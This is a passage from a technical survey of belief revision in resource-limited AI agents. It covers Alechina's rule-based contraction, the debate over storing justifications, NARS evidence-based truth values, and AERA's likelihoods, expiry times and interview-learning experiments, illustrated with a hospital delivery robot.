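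Preferences determine which premise is weakest. The agent gives each observation a numerical quality, for example a higher one for something it saw than for something it heard. A justification has the quality of its weakest premise, and a belief's preference is the quality of its best justification. Suppose "the lift worked at 9:00" has quality 9 and "nothing has changed since 9:00" has quality 4. Together they support "the lift works" with preference 4. The robot then sees a notice, with quality 7, and derives "the lift does not work", with preference 7. It gives up the less preferred of the two conflicting beliefs, "the lift works", and traces it back to its weakest premise, "nothing has changed since 9:00", which it also gives up. It correctly keeps the observation made at 9:00. The variant also removes "use the east lift" and "arrive by 9:40".

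This works only because the robot stored "nothing has changed since 9:00" as a separate belief. It can't revise its rules, so if the assumption had been part of a rule such as "a lift that worked at 9:00 works all morning", the robot would have had to delete the observation.

The algorithm runs in time proportional to kr + n, where r is the number of rules, k the largest number of premises in a rule and n the number of beliefs. This is because each rule produces at most one justification, which appears in at most k + 1 lists, and the agent removes it from each list only once. For 1,000 rules with up to five premises each and 2,000 beliefs, that is at most about 10,000 elementary steps. Working out the preferences adds time proportional to n log n + kr, mostly for sorting the observations by quality and passing the results through the rules.

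Alechina and colleagues prove that this contraction satisfies all the basic AGM postulates except recovery. If an agent has the single rule "if A, then B" and believes A and B, giving up B also removes A, and adding B back doesn't restore A. Given the Cleopatra example, this is a small loss. They also prove that no other way of giving up a belief removes a less valuable set, where a set's value is that of its most preferred member. But every way of giving up a belief has to remove that belief, which is already the most preferred one the algorithm removes, so the theorem doesn't limit how many others are removed with it. Finding the smallest set to remove would take exponential time.

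To revise its beliefs, the agent adds the new information, applies all its rules and then gives up the less preferred belief in each contradictory pair. The belief it gives up can be the new information, so revision does not satisfy the success postulate. This seems an improvement for a robot that listens to visitors. A later article, *Preference-based belief revision for rule-based agents* (Alechina, Jago and Logan, 2008), shows that revision also takes only polynomial time.

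The agent needs less computation because its language is restricted. To check for consistency, it only has to look for a fact and its negation. However, it can't state that the parcel is on either the ground floor or the third, and it can't reason by cases. If its rules imply that the parcel will arrive by noon whether or not the lift works, it can't conclude this until it knows whether the lift works. The agent is logically omniscient in a sense, since it believes everything that follows from its beliefs in this logic, but only because so little follows.

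### Should an agent remember its reasons?

Truth maintenance and Alechina's algorithm both rely on stored justifications. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in his 1986 book *Change in View* that people don't keep such records and shouldn't try to. Memory and attention are limited, and storing the reasons for every belief would clutter the mind with information people rarely need. Harman concluded that people can reasonably keep believing something after forgetting why, unless they have a special reason to doubt it.

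Psychological experiments support the claim about what people do. In a well-known 1975 study, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores that the experimenters had fixed in advance. After the experimenters explained this, participants with high scores still rated their own ability higher than those with low scores did. Harman thinks this happens because people don't keep track of what their beliefs rest on, so they can't tell when the evidence for one of them has gone. People who forget their reasons can therefore be left with beliefs they no longer have evidence for.

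Gärdenfors similarly argued that keeping track of sources takes a lot of resources and brings little benefit, because an agent rarely loses the justification for a belief. He hoped that an entrenchment ranking could make stored reasons unnecessary. If giving up one belief always removes another, the ranking already shows that the first supports the second. But he conceded that this definition of a reason allows beliefs to support one another in a circle.

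Doyle replies that a useful program doesn't have to reason as people do. He adds that an agent can record its reasons without consulting them at every step, and that it can also follow Harman's principle by giving each belief an extra justification with an empty inlist and "someone has challenged this belief" on the outlist. The belief then stays in after its original evidence has gone, until someone challenges it.

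Doyle also disputes Gärdenfors's comparison of how much computation each approach takes. Revising beliefs with a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time, which is more than relabelling takes when no justification uses an outlist. A ranking that reflects which beliefs support which has to change whenever the agent's reasons change, and Doyle argues that updating it should then take roughly as much computation as updating the reasons. He admits that he has not analysed this precisely, so his argument shifts the burden of proof to Gärdenfors but doesn't settle the matter.

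How much an agent should remember seems to depend on how often it loses the evidence for its beliefs. A hospital robot loses evidence every day because its observations go out of date, though Gärdenfors may be right that this is rare for people's beliefs about history or geography. Recording justifications also takes little memory, at least on this scale, since the robot with 1,000 rules needs at most 6,000 references to them. Schwartz (2014), in *Dynamic Reasoning Systems*, proposes labelling every belief with when it entered memory and which beliefs it came from. A robot that learns its camera was faulty this morning can then find everything it concluded from the pictures, instead of having to doubt all its beliefs or none.

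Harman's advice to discard justifications makes more sense for beliefs that many independent observations have confirmed. A robot that has used the same corridor for a year doesn't need to remember when it first saw the floor plan. But if it deletes the justification for "arrive by 9:40" while the parcel is still on its way, it won't know to warn the ward when the lift fails.

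## How does NARS store beliefs as amounts of evidence?

When two beliefs conflict, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) keeps the evidence for both and adds it together, whereas most methods of belief revision have the agent give up one of the beliefs. Wang designed NARS for an agent with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system combines a formal language called Narsese, a set of inference rules, and a memory with rules for what to process next and what to forget.

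### Truth as a summary of experience

In NARS, a statement's truth value measures how far the system's experience supports it, so two copies of the program with different histories can reasonably give the same statement different truth values. Standard logic instead defines truth by a complete description of the world, which an agent that observes only part of the world doesn't have.

The simplest statements have the form "S → P", meaning that S is a kind of P. Wang (2012), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, counts evidence for them from both instances and properties. For "birds are animals", a robin is positive evidence if the system knows it as a bird and as an animal, and negative evidence if the system knows it only as a bird. Being an organism, a property of animals, is positive evidence if birds have it too. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total amount, the truth value consists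 of two numbers:

- **Frequency:** f = w⁺/w, the share of the evidence that is positive.
- **Confidence:** c = w/(w + k), where k is a positive constant, usually 1.

Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the amount the system will have after k more units arrive. In *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Wang (2001) wanted a measure that is zero without evidence, rises as evidence accumulates and approaches 1. Many functions meet these requirements, and he chose this ratio because it shows how stable the frequency is. If k is 1 and all nine observations so far are positive, the confidence is 0.9, and one more observation cannot bring the frequency below 0.9.

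Frequency and confidence distinguish the two robots that both gave the east lift a probability of 0.5. The robot that found the lift working on 500 of 1,000 mornings holds a belief with a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.999. The new robot's belief has a confidence of 0 and no frequency.

To choose between different answers, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, e = c(f − ½) + ½, which is the same as (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). With k = 2, this is Laplace's formula for the probability of the next success. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" because it determines how cautious the system is. For example, if one option has succeeded 19 times out of 20, an option that has never failed reaches the same expectation after six successes when k = 1, but only after nine when k = 2. Wang sees no way to show that either value is better.

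NARS measures evidence in idealized units. A confidence of 0.9 means that the belief is as strong as if nine perfect observations supported it, however the system arrived at it. If a user types in a statement without a truth value, the program described in Wang's book assigns it f = 1 and c = 0.9, which is equivalent to nine perfect observations.

### Merging beliefs that disagree

Suppose the robot's camera recorded that the east lift worked at 9:00, with f = 1 and c = 0.9, and a visitor reports that it did not work at 9:00, with f = 0 and c = 0.5. The revision rule converts each confidence into an amount of evidence, w = kc/(1 − c), and adds the amounts. With k = 1:

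| Source | f | c | Positive evidence | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Visitor | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged belief | 0.9 | 0.91 | 9 | 10 |

The confidence rises even though the sources disagree, because it measures only the amount of evidence. The disagreement appears in the frequency, and the expectation falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The result is a weighted average. Temple University's *Inference Rules* points out that Dempster's rule instead keeps what the sources have in common.

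NARS keeps the two original beliefs as well as the merged one, so its memory can contain contradictions. These contradictions don't spread, because its rules combine only premises that share a term and draw only conclusions related to those premises. For example, a conflict about the lift can't lead to a conclusion about a fire in the pharmacy.

### Counting evidence only once

If NARS merged the new belief with the camera's report again, it would count the same nine units of evidence twice, and repeating this could make the belief almost certain. To prevent this, NARS stores an evidential base with each belief, a list of the inputs from which it derived the belief. It merges two beliefs only if their lists have no input in common.

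If two beliefs' lists of evidence overlap, NARS uses the belief with the higher confidence and leaves the other out. Suppose one belief about the lift rests on reports 1 and 2, with confidence 0.8, and another rests on reports 2 and 3, with confidence 0.7. NARS uses the first, so report 3 has no effect unless NARS draws a conclusion from it alone. Wang accepts this loss because separating the contribution of each report would take too much computation.

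The lists also have a maximum length, so the system eventually drops some entries and may count distant evidence twice. More seriously, NARS treats every input as new evidence, even if it repeats an earlier one. If a visitor says ten times that the lift works, NARS with its default settings counts this as 90 units of evidence and assigns a confidence of 0.99. The lists also can't show that two porters heard the same rumour.

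### What inference does to confidence

NARS also draws conclusions from pairs of statements that share a term M. The first premise has truth value (f₁, c₁) and the second (f₂, c₂). All three rules below lead to "S → P":

| Rule | Premises | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P; S → M | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | M → P; M → S | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂ / (f₂c₁c₂ + k) |
| Abduction | P → M; S → M | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂ / (f₁c₁c₂ + k) |

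Each step of deduction lowers confidence. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with f = 1 and c = 0.9, NARS concludes that robins are animals with a confidence of 0.81. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) reports the same result from a working program. A conclusion from seven such premises has a confidence of only 0.48, so long arguments carry little weight against direct observation.

Induction treats the shared term as a single case. If the east lift is slow and is a hospital lift, the robot can conclude that hospital lifts are slow, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. One case provides at most one unit of evidence, so with k = 1 the confidence can't exceed 0.5. But the revision rule can add up the evidence from separate cases, so nine slow hospital lifts bring the confidence to 0.88.

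These rules also let a failed prediction weaken the beliefs behind it. Temple University's notes include a log of NARS running on three abstract statements, which could stand for the following beliefs about a notice:

| Statement | Before (f, c) | After (f, c) |
|---|---|---|
| This notice is an engineer's notice | 1, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.64 |
| Engineers' notices are accurate | 1, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.48 |
| This notice is accurate | 0, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.81 |

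The first two statements imply that the notice is accurate, but the system has strong evidence that it isn't. In AGM revision, the agent would have to give up at least one of these three statements. NARS instead lowers the frequency of the first two, and lowers it more for the one with less evidence.

### Dated beliefs

In NARS, an event is a statement whose truth value holds only for a certain period. The system records when it stored the statement, measured in its own working cycles, and whether the event was past, present or future at that moment. According to Wang, the revision rule does not merge beliefs with different times. The system therefore keeps "the lift worked at 9:00" and "the lift is out of order at 10:00" as separate beliefs instead of averaging them.

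The robot still needs to know whether the lift works at 9:50. If no belief matches the time of the question, the system in Wang's book answers with the most recent earlier one. It can also turn a dated belief into a timeless one, on the reasoning that what is true now may always be true. This keeps the frequency but reduces the confidence from c to c/(c + k), so 0.9 becomes 0.47. Ten separate sightings of the lift working bring the timeless belief's confidence up to 0.9. The reduction does not depend on the observation's age.

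In 2020, Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse presented OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for real-time use, with a rule that does depend on age. When ONA carries a belief to another time, it keeps the frequency and multiplies the confidence by β^|Δt|, where |Δt| is the number of time steps between the two times and β is a constant below 1. With β = 0.8, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.72 after one step and to about 0.10 after ten.

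As the confidence falls, the expectation approaches 0.5, so ONA's rule represents the growing ignorance that Driankov and Lang found missing from survivor functions. But ONA applies a single β to everything it has observed, so beliefs about lifts and parked trolleys lose confidence at the same rate. The robot also cannot return to the lift's long-run average of 0.8 unless it has stored that average as a separate, timeless belief.

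### Priority and forgetting

NARS can't apply its rules to every pair of beliefs. It groups beliefs into concepts, such as "east lift". In each cycle it picks a concept, then a task within that concept, such as a question, and then a belief to use on the task. It is more likely to pick items with higher priority, but it can still pick the others. Each cycle takes roughly constant time, so the robot can stop whenever it has to act and use the best answer found so far.

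*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes three numbers that the system gives each concept and task. Priority is the item's current share of the system's attention, durability is the fraction of priority that remains after a fixed period, and quality sets a minimum below which priority doesn't decay. With a durability of 0.5, a priority of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one period and 0.2 after two. If the item turns up again, the system raises its priority. Memory has a fixed size, and when it is full the system deletes the item with the lowest priority to make room for a new one. Deleting a concept also deletes the beliefs stored in it.

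This keeps memory and processing within fixed limits, but it doesn't protect the robot from stale beliefs, because priority mostly follows use and relevance. If the robot plans trips in the east lift all day, its belief that the lift works keeps a high priority after the motor fails. An accurate belief about a storeroom it rarely visits may disappear. The robot's answer to a question also depends on what else it was doing, so it may answer the same question differently later in the day.

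### The dispute with probability theory

Each belief in NARS rests on the evidence that the system happened to use for it, which is rarely all the relevant evidence it has. A Bayesian agent instead has a single consistent set of probabilities, all based on the same body of evidence, and new evidence may in principle change any of them. Wang argues that a system with limited resources can't maintain such a set. He also doesn't treat frequency as an estimate of a probability, because a system that is open to any experience can't assume that its frequencies will ever converge. In his view, the Dutch book argument shows that consistency is desirable, but not that such a system can achieve it.

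These are good reasons not to expect consistency across a large memory, but weaker reasons to abandon probability, because particle filters and other approximations also work with limited resources. For a single statement with directly counted evidence, a Bayesian who starts with the equivalent of k imaginary observations, half of them positive, gets exactly Wang's expectation.

The Bayesian objection is stronger against the rules of inference. Suppose that 90 per cent of S's are M's and 90 per cent of M's are P's. Under probability theory, the share of S's that are P's could be anything from none to all, depending on how S's and P's overlap. NARS has no information about the overlap, but it multiplies the frequencies and gets 0.81. It also reduces the confidence, to 0.66 if both premises had a confidence of 0.9, but a Bayesian would still ask why 0.81 is the right frequency.

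Wang derives his functions by working out what should follow when every value is 0 or 1. He then chooses the simplest function that fits those cases and extends it to the values in between. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty* counts a conclusion as valid if the available evidence supports it. Wang does not claim that the results are correct probabilities.

That standard doesn't seem strict enough to select the right function. In Wang's 2001 version of deduction, a fully positive premise and a fully negative one always gave a fully negative conclusion. From "birds are animals" and "tigers are not birds", the system would have inferred that tigers are not animals. The current function gives this conclusion a confidence of zero. A probabilist would have rejected the earlier version immediately, since the share of birds that are animals gives no information about animals that aren't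 birds.

Ben Goertzel and colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, to keep some features of NARS while remaining compatible with probability theory. PLN also uses term probabilities, such as the probability that a randomly chosen object is a bird. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares the two systems' formulas for cases where these probabilities are very uncertain. Goertzel multiplied frequency (called "strength" in PLN) by confidence in one example for each of the three rules. The last column of the table shows what the current NARS functions give for the same examples with the usual k = 1.

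| Rule | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's calculation | NARS with current functions and k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Goertzel concluded that the systems often give similar products of frequency and confidence, though the individual values differ. The close matches depend on his choices to use an older deduction function, set k = 0.5, and drop the parts of PLN's formulas that contain term probabilities. With these choices, the two deduction products are algebraically identical. The product also doesn't distinguish strong evidence against a statement from no evidence at all, because it is zero in both cases.

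The comparison therefore gives NARS only limited support from probability theory. Goertzel expects NARS and PLN to reach very different conclusions when term probabilities are well known, especially in induction and abduction, where PLN uses Bayes' rule. He also suspects that NARS depends on hidden assumptions similar to independence.

### A paradox about goals

NARS also reasons about what to do. It measures how desirable an event is by how strongly the event implies the system's overall desired state. If food is a goal and pressing a button leads to food, pressing the button also becomes a goal.

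Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, found that this goes wrong when the system tries to avoid something. Designers have usually expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose the system believes that pressing a button is followed by no hurt with a frequency of 0.9, but that pressing it while a light is on is followed by hurt with a frequency of 0.7. The system then presses the button needlessly, as a way to achieve "not hurt". It may even press the button while the light is on, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7.

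Xu's solution adds anti-goals, events that the system tries not to bring about. If pressing leads to hurt and hurt is an anti-goal, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The fact that hurt doesn't usually follow pressing no longer gives the system a reason to press. To justify an action as prevention, the system needs evidence that hurt follows without the action but not with it.

Xu tested this on a small program in four situations, where it had to either press a button or refrain from pressing it, to get food or to avoid hurt. The program pressed the button at random for 80 cycles, then followed its own conclusions for another 80, and reached the right decision in all four situations. This shows that the repair works in the cases it was designed for, but with only one button and one light, the program never had to weigh many competing goals.

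### From English to Narsese

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems in English. Each problem comes with a translation into first-order logic, a Narsese program and the correct answer (true, false or uncertain). The 400 easy problems take one or two reasoning steps, another 300 take three to five, and the remaining 300 take six to nine.

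To check each translation, Gabriel and Wang loaded the program into ONA, let it run for 20 cycles and asked the question. They counted a frequency of at least 0.5 as "true", at most 0.05 as "false", and anything else, including no answer, as "uncertain". The benchmark can test whether a language model produces Narsese that leads ONA to the right answer. It can't measure ONA's own accuracy, because Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems ONA answered correctly.

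The test also leaves out confidence, the feature that most distinguishes NARS, so a conclusion with hardly any evidence can count as true. Some translations also change the meaning. For example, "If A, then B or C" becomes two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", which are together a much stronger claim. Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model, Phi-2, to predict the answers directly from the English text. They describe its early results as encouraging but give no accuracy figures, and the model doesn't produce Narsese.

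Wang designed NARS's priorities and forgetting for a large memory of competing beliefs, but neither 2026 project tests NARS under that condition. Brady's program, based on ONA, does show learning on a small scale. It twice experienced seeing food, grabbing it and then having it. When it was then given the goal of having food, it grabbed the food by itself. Brady warns that the program may fail to find longer plans, depending on how many cycles it gets, which concepts have priority and how high the threshold for acting is. A hospital robot with thousands of beliefs would depend heavily on those settings.

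## How does AERA give every fact a likelihood and an expiry time?

NARS can lower its confidence in an old observation, but it does not store a time at which the observation expires. AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), an architecture for controlling machinery, stores an expiry time for every fact. Its designers built defeasibility, degrees of likelihood and time limits into the smallest unit of its memory. Nivel and colleagues see NARS as AERA's closest relative. They think NARS makes real-time control difficult because it handles time only at the edge of its logic, but they concede that it is better than AERA at forming abstractions.

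### Facts and counter-facts

A fact in AERA consists of an observed event, a likelihood from 0 to 1, and the time interval during which the system assumes the event holds. The robot might store "the east lift works" with a likelihood of 1 and an interval from 9:00 to 10:00. The fact expires when its interval ends, unless reasoning that needs it is already waiting to run.

A counter-fact records that the system did not observe something during an interval. For example, if the robot expects the lift doors to open between 9:30 and 9:31 and has no evidence by 9:31 that they did, it stores a counter-fact. The doors may have stayed shut, or the robot may have been too busy to process the camera image that showed them opening. AERA allows for the second possibility by giving the counter-fact a higher likelihood when the prediction is more useful for the robot's current goals, since a busy system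 is less likely to have discarded useful evidence. This is a sensible guess, but it doesn't account for evidence the system never received, so a robot whose camera was pointing the wrong way could still give the counter-fact a high likelihood.

AERA can combine several facts into a compound, which takes the lowest likelihood among them and the period that all their intervals share:

| Fact | Likelihood | Interval |
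|---|---|---|
| The east lift works | 0.8 | 9:00–10:00 |
| The corridor is clear | 0.6 | 9:20–9:50 |
| The east lift works and the corridor is clear | 0.6 | 9:20–9:50 |

The rule for likelihoods is less cautious than the rule for intervals. If 0.8 and 0.6 were probabilities, the result, 0.6, would be the highest possible probability that both facts are true.

Survivor functions derive a fact's expiry time from the rate at which facts of the same kind stop being true. AERA instead learns the timing of its predictions from experience. If the doors opened eight seconds after somebody pressed the button, it predicts the same delay next time. As it gathers more cases, it averages the delays. Nivel and colleagues give no formula for how long a direct observation should hold.

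In the 2013 formulas, a fact's likelihood doesn't fall as the fact gets older. The robot would trust its 9:00 observation as much at 9:59 as at 9:01, and then stop using it at 10:00. The formulas also give every sensor reading a likelihood of 1, so a blurred image counts as much as a sharp one. *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (Eberding and Thórisson, 2023) proposes combining AERA with probabilistic methods that handle sensor noise and imprecise movements.

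### Models that predict and set goals

AERA's general knowledge consists of models, which are small rules with a left-hand and a right-hand pattern. One model might be "if somebody presses the button, the lift doors open eight seconds later". The system can use it in three ways:

- **Forwards.** The robot sees a porter press the button and predicts that the doors will open.
- **Backwards from a goal.** The robot wants the doors to open, so it sets itself the sub-goal of having the button pressed. Other models break this down further until the system reaches a command that a motor can carry out.
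- **Backwards from an observation.** The robot sees the doors open and assumes that somebody pressed the button.

One model can set conditions on another. A positive condition predicts that the other model will succeed, and a negative one predicts that it will fail. AERA decides whether to use the model by comparing its most likely positive condition with its most likely negative one. The condition "if there is an out-of-order notice, the button model will fail" works much like an undercutting defeater, because it blocks the inference from the button to the doors.

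When a condition blocks a model, AERA still makes the prediction, but in a "silent" mode that prevents other models from using it. If the doors open despite the notice, AERA finds that the condition was wrong and looks for a better one.

### Reliability and likelihood

AERA measures how well a model has predicted so far with the formula

reliability = successes / (trials + 1)

A model with 8 successes in 10 trials has a reliability of 8/11, or about 0.73. Nivel and colleagues describe this as the success rate, 8/10, multiplied by a measure of experience, 10/11. NARS stores these two numbers separately, as frequency and confidence (with the usual k = 1). AERA loses information by multiplying them. For example, one success in one trial gives 0.5, almost the same as 500 successes in 1,000.

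The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models in the chain that led to it. Suppose the robot uses two models, each with a reliability of 0.73. It uses the first to predict that the lift will come, and the second to predict from this that the parcel will arrive by 9:40. The arrival then has a likelihood of 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. A chain of four such models gives a likelihood of about 0.28.

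Multiplying assumes the models fail independently. Suppose each model held on 8 of the same 10 mornings. If both failed on the same two mornings, perhaps because the power was off, both held on 8. If they failed on different mornings, both held on only 6. Independence would imply an average of 6.4. The likelihood of 0.53 is lower than any of these rates out of 10 because the formula also discounts each model for its short record. With 800 successes in 1,000 trials each, the product would be 0.64, but it would still assume independence.

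AERA makes inconsistent assumptions about how facts depend on each other. It multiplies likelihoods along a chain, which assumes the steps are independent. But it gives a compound the lowest likelihood among its facts, which assumes that whenever the least likely fact is true, the others are too. The likelihoods are therefore better understood as scores for ranking predictions than as probabilities.

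### How a model is born, suspended and deleted

AERA learns when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal without having predicted it. A small program then searches recent inputs for something that came before the result and might explain it. The program skips inputs that existing models have already used, replaces specific values with variables, and builds one or more new models. Nivel and colleagues describe this as closer to guessing than proving, because the program takes the fact that an input came earlier as a sign that it caused the result.

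The system then tests these guesses by creating a monitor for every prediction about what will actually happen, including silent ones. Each monitor collects evidence until the prediction's deadline. The evidence with the highest likelihood decides the outcome, whereas NARS adds up the evidence on both sides. If no evidence arrives by the deadline, the prediction counts as a failure.

When a prediction fails, AERA cancels any predictions it had based on it, along with any reasoning that was waiting to use it. For example, if the lift doesn't come, the robot also drops its prediction that the parcel will arrive by 9:40, much as a truth maintenance system would.

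If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA phases it out. The model then makes only silent predictions, and it returns to normal use if these raise its reliability back above the threshold. AERA deletes a model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, or if the system hasn't used it for a long time.

A long record makes a model slow to change status. Suppose the first threshold is 0.6 and the lift breaks down for good, so that a model which relies on it now fails every time:

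| Record before the breakdown | Reliability | Failures needed to fall below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 trials | 0.82 | 5 |
| 900 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.90 | 500 |

The robot could keep using the second model for months. Nivel and colleagues correct this by calculating a temporary reliability from a fixed number of trials and using it to decide whether to phase a model in or out.

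They only outline the method, leaving out details that affect how many failures it takes for the model to fall below the threshold. Suppose the fixed number is 20, so the system shrinks the long record to 18 successes in 20 trials. If it adds each new result to this short record and shrinks it to 20 trials again, the model falls below the threshold after 8 failures. If it goes back to the full record each time, that takes 429 failures, so the correction achieves little.

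When the record is short, a few unlucky failures can suspend a good model. The correction also applies only to phasing models in and out, so until a model is phased out, AERA still calculates the likelihood of its predictions from the full record.

### Models that disagree

Nivel and colleagues use buses to show how AERA refines a rule that is too general. The system wants to get to Reykjavik University and starts with a model in which a bus of any colour, line number and number plate goes there. It then observes four buses and adds conditions to the model:

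| Bus | Did it go to the university? | Conditions added |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, line 19, SX445 | yes | this exact bus succeeds |
| Yellow, line 19, KH203 | yes | this exact bus succeeds; any yellow 19 succeeds |
| Yellow, line 14, PK238 | no | this exact bus fails |
| Yellow, line 15, UH714 | no | this exact bus fails; any yellow bus fails, unless it is a 19 |

The specific and general conditions stay in memory together and compete. After the second bus, "any yellow 19 succeeds" has a reliability of 2/3. After the fourth, it drops to 2/5 even though no number 19 has failed, because the system now divides the two successes by all four observations plus one. "Any yellow bus fails" then also has a reliability of 2/5.

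Without the exception for line 19, these two conditions would tie whenever a new yellow 19 arrived. The penguin example in default logic had the same problem, and a programmer had to rank the rules to solve it. AERA adds the exception itself when it detects that the pattern for failure also covers the pattern for success.

If only line 19 goes to the university, the conditions for individual buses should eventually disappear because they perform poorly or aren't used. The system also learns to ignore number plates when it plans. Once it has reached the university without checking a plate, it builds a simpler model that mentions only the colour and the line number. It can't yet tell whether colour matters, because all four buses were yellow.

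AERA also tolerates contradictory facts. It can store both that the blue component of an object's colour is 128 and that it is 96. It doesn't look for a consistent set of beliefs, and the priorities of its reasoning tasks determine which fact it deals with first.

### Deciding which reasoning to do

Whenever an input matches a model, AERA creates a job, which is a request to apply that model to that input. There are usually more jobs than it has time for, so it gives each one a priority, which it recalculates frequently. The calculation starts with urgency:

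urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left of any input + U)

Here U is a positive constant that keeps the least urgent input's urgency from being zero. An input's expected value is its urgency multiplied by its likelihood. AERA calculates the priority of a forward prediction by multiplying the input's expected value by the model's utility. A model's utility is the expected value of the most valuable unachieved goal it has produced, divided by the highest such value for any model.

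Suppose the robot has a prediction about the lift that expires in 10 minutes and an observation about the linen store that expires in 40, the longest of any input. With U = 10 minutes, the calculation might be:

| | Lift | Linen store |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 − 10/50 = 0.8 | 1 − 40/50 = 0.2 |
| Likelihood | 0.53 | 1 |
| Expected value | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Priority | 0.42 | 0.1 |

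The robot processes the information about the lift first, although that information is less certain. If more urgent jobs keep arriving, AERA may cancel the linen job before the robot gets to it, and the robot will then never reach a conclusion about the linen.

When AERA reasons backwards from a goal, it uses the expected value of the goal and the model's usefulness for making predictions. A goal loses value if AERA predicts it will be achieved anyway. For instance, the robot has little reason to press the button if a porter has already called the lift.

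"Expected value" is a misleading name, because the formula doesn't include how much the robot would gain or lose. A blood delivery and a laundry delivery that were equally urgent and equally likely to succeed would have the same value, unless the programmer gave their top-level goals different weights. The urgency formula is also flawed as printed, because it gives an expired input the maximum urgency of 1, although Nivel and colleagues write that an expired goal's urgency is zero.

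Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning that defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice of action minus what the agent loses by taking the time to compute. AERA instead uses priorities, which take less computation because they measure how urgent, likely and relevant an input is without estimating whether reasoning about it would change what the agent does.

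AERA can also reduce its workload by ignoring facts and predictions below a minimum likelihood, which keeps chains of reasoning short. With a minimum of 0.3, a chain of models that each have a reliability of 0.73 stops being useful after three steps. The system can reduce its workload further by raising the thresholds for models or lowering the priority of some goals. It could in principle learn when to do this by modeling its own performance, but the version that Nivel and colleagues tested did not use this ability.

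### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested a version of AERA called S1 in two experiments. In each, S1 watched one person interview another in a simulated video conference, where they appeared as animated figures on either side of a table. S1 received the positions of their bodies, the output of a speech recognizer and information about the pitch of their voices. It then took the role of either interviewer or interviewee and talked to a person in the other role.

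| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | asking someone to move cubes and spheres | interviewing someone about recycling |
| Language | a few fixed phrases | 100 permitted words |
| Time spent observing | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the programmers gave S1 commands for moving its hand, grasping, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. They also gave it categories for object type, colour, speech and the speakers' roles, as well as top-level goals. One goal in the first experiment was to please the interviewer, which meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. In the second experiment, both the interviewer and the interviewee earned a reward when the interviewee spoke. S1 received no grammar in that experiment.

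In a companion report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues call this kind of starting knowledge the "Masterplan" and say they wrote it by hand for each domain. The Masterplan of an earlier prototype takes up about twenty pages, more than half of them on speech.

In the first experiment, S1 learned to take turns, to connect the word "there" with a pointing gesture, and to use "it" for an object mentioned earlier. It also learned that it must grasp an object before moving it, and that it can get an object moved by asking the other person. In the second experiment, S1 learned to put words in the right order, ask questions in a suitable sequence and give appropriate answers.

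The best evidence that S1 used its learned models to look ahead comes from a variation on the second experiment. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt when the interview was about to run out of time. When S1 was the interviewer, the person answering deliberately took longer than usual over the first questions, which S1 had never seen happen. S1 predicted that the interview would miss its deadline, and interrupted.

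The researchers judged S1 mainly by inspecting the videos, and they found no errors by S1. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding sequences of events that recur with similar timing. In the second experiment, one pattern of 49 events occurred in the same order and with similar timing whether two people talked, S1 asked the questions or S1 answered them. The patterns between two people were somewhat more complex. This analysis is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of an interview, but it doesn't measure whether its answers were right.

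The results are impressive for a system that learned by watching, but the design of the experiments limits what they show. S1 watched two of its developers, and in the second experiment it was tested with one of them. Nivel and colleagues argue that its skills should carry over to other people because the participants were not actors and followed no script, but they did not test this. S1 also had no fixed time limit at which it could have failed. It kept observing until it could predict all the main types of event, so the observation times show how long it needed to succeed.

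Nivel and colleagues don't report how many turns they checked for errors. The sessions in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes. At the pace of the conversations S1 had observed, half an hour would contain about 200 turns. Even if none of those 200 turns contained an error, the true error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent.

The experiments also provide little evidence about likelihoods and expiry times specifically, because the researchers did not test a version of AERA without them. They did compare S1 with an earlier program, Gandalf, and found that the pace of S1's conversations was closer to that of two people talking. The rules of the interview stayed the same after S1 had learned them, so S1 never had to abandon a model that had been right for thousands of turns, the way the hospital robot must when the lift breaks down.

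Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that because AERA learned only from surprises, it had difficulty with causes it couldn't observe directly and had no curiosity that would lead it to try things out. They thought it was too early to judge whether the system would work on a larger scale.

### Later versions

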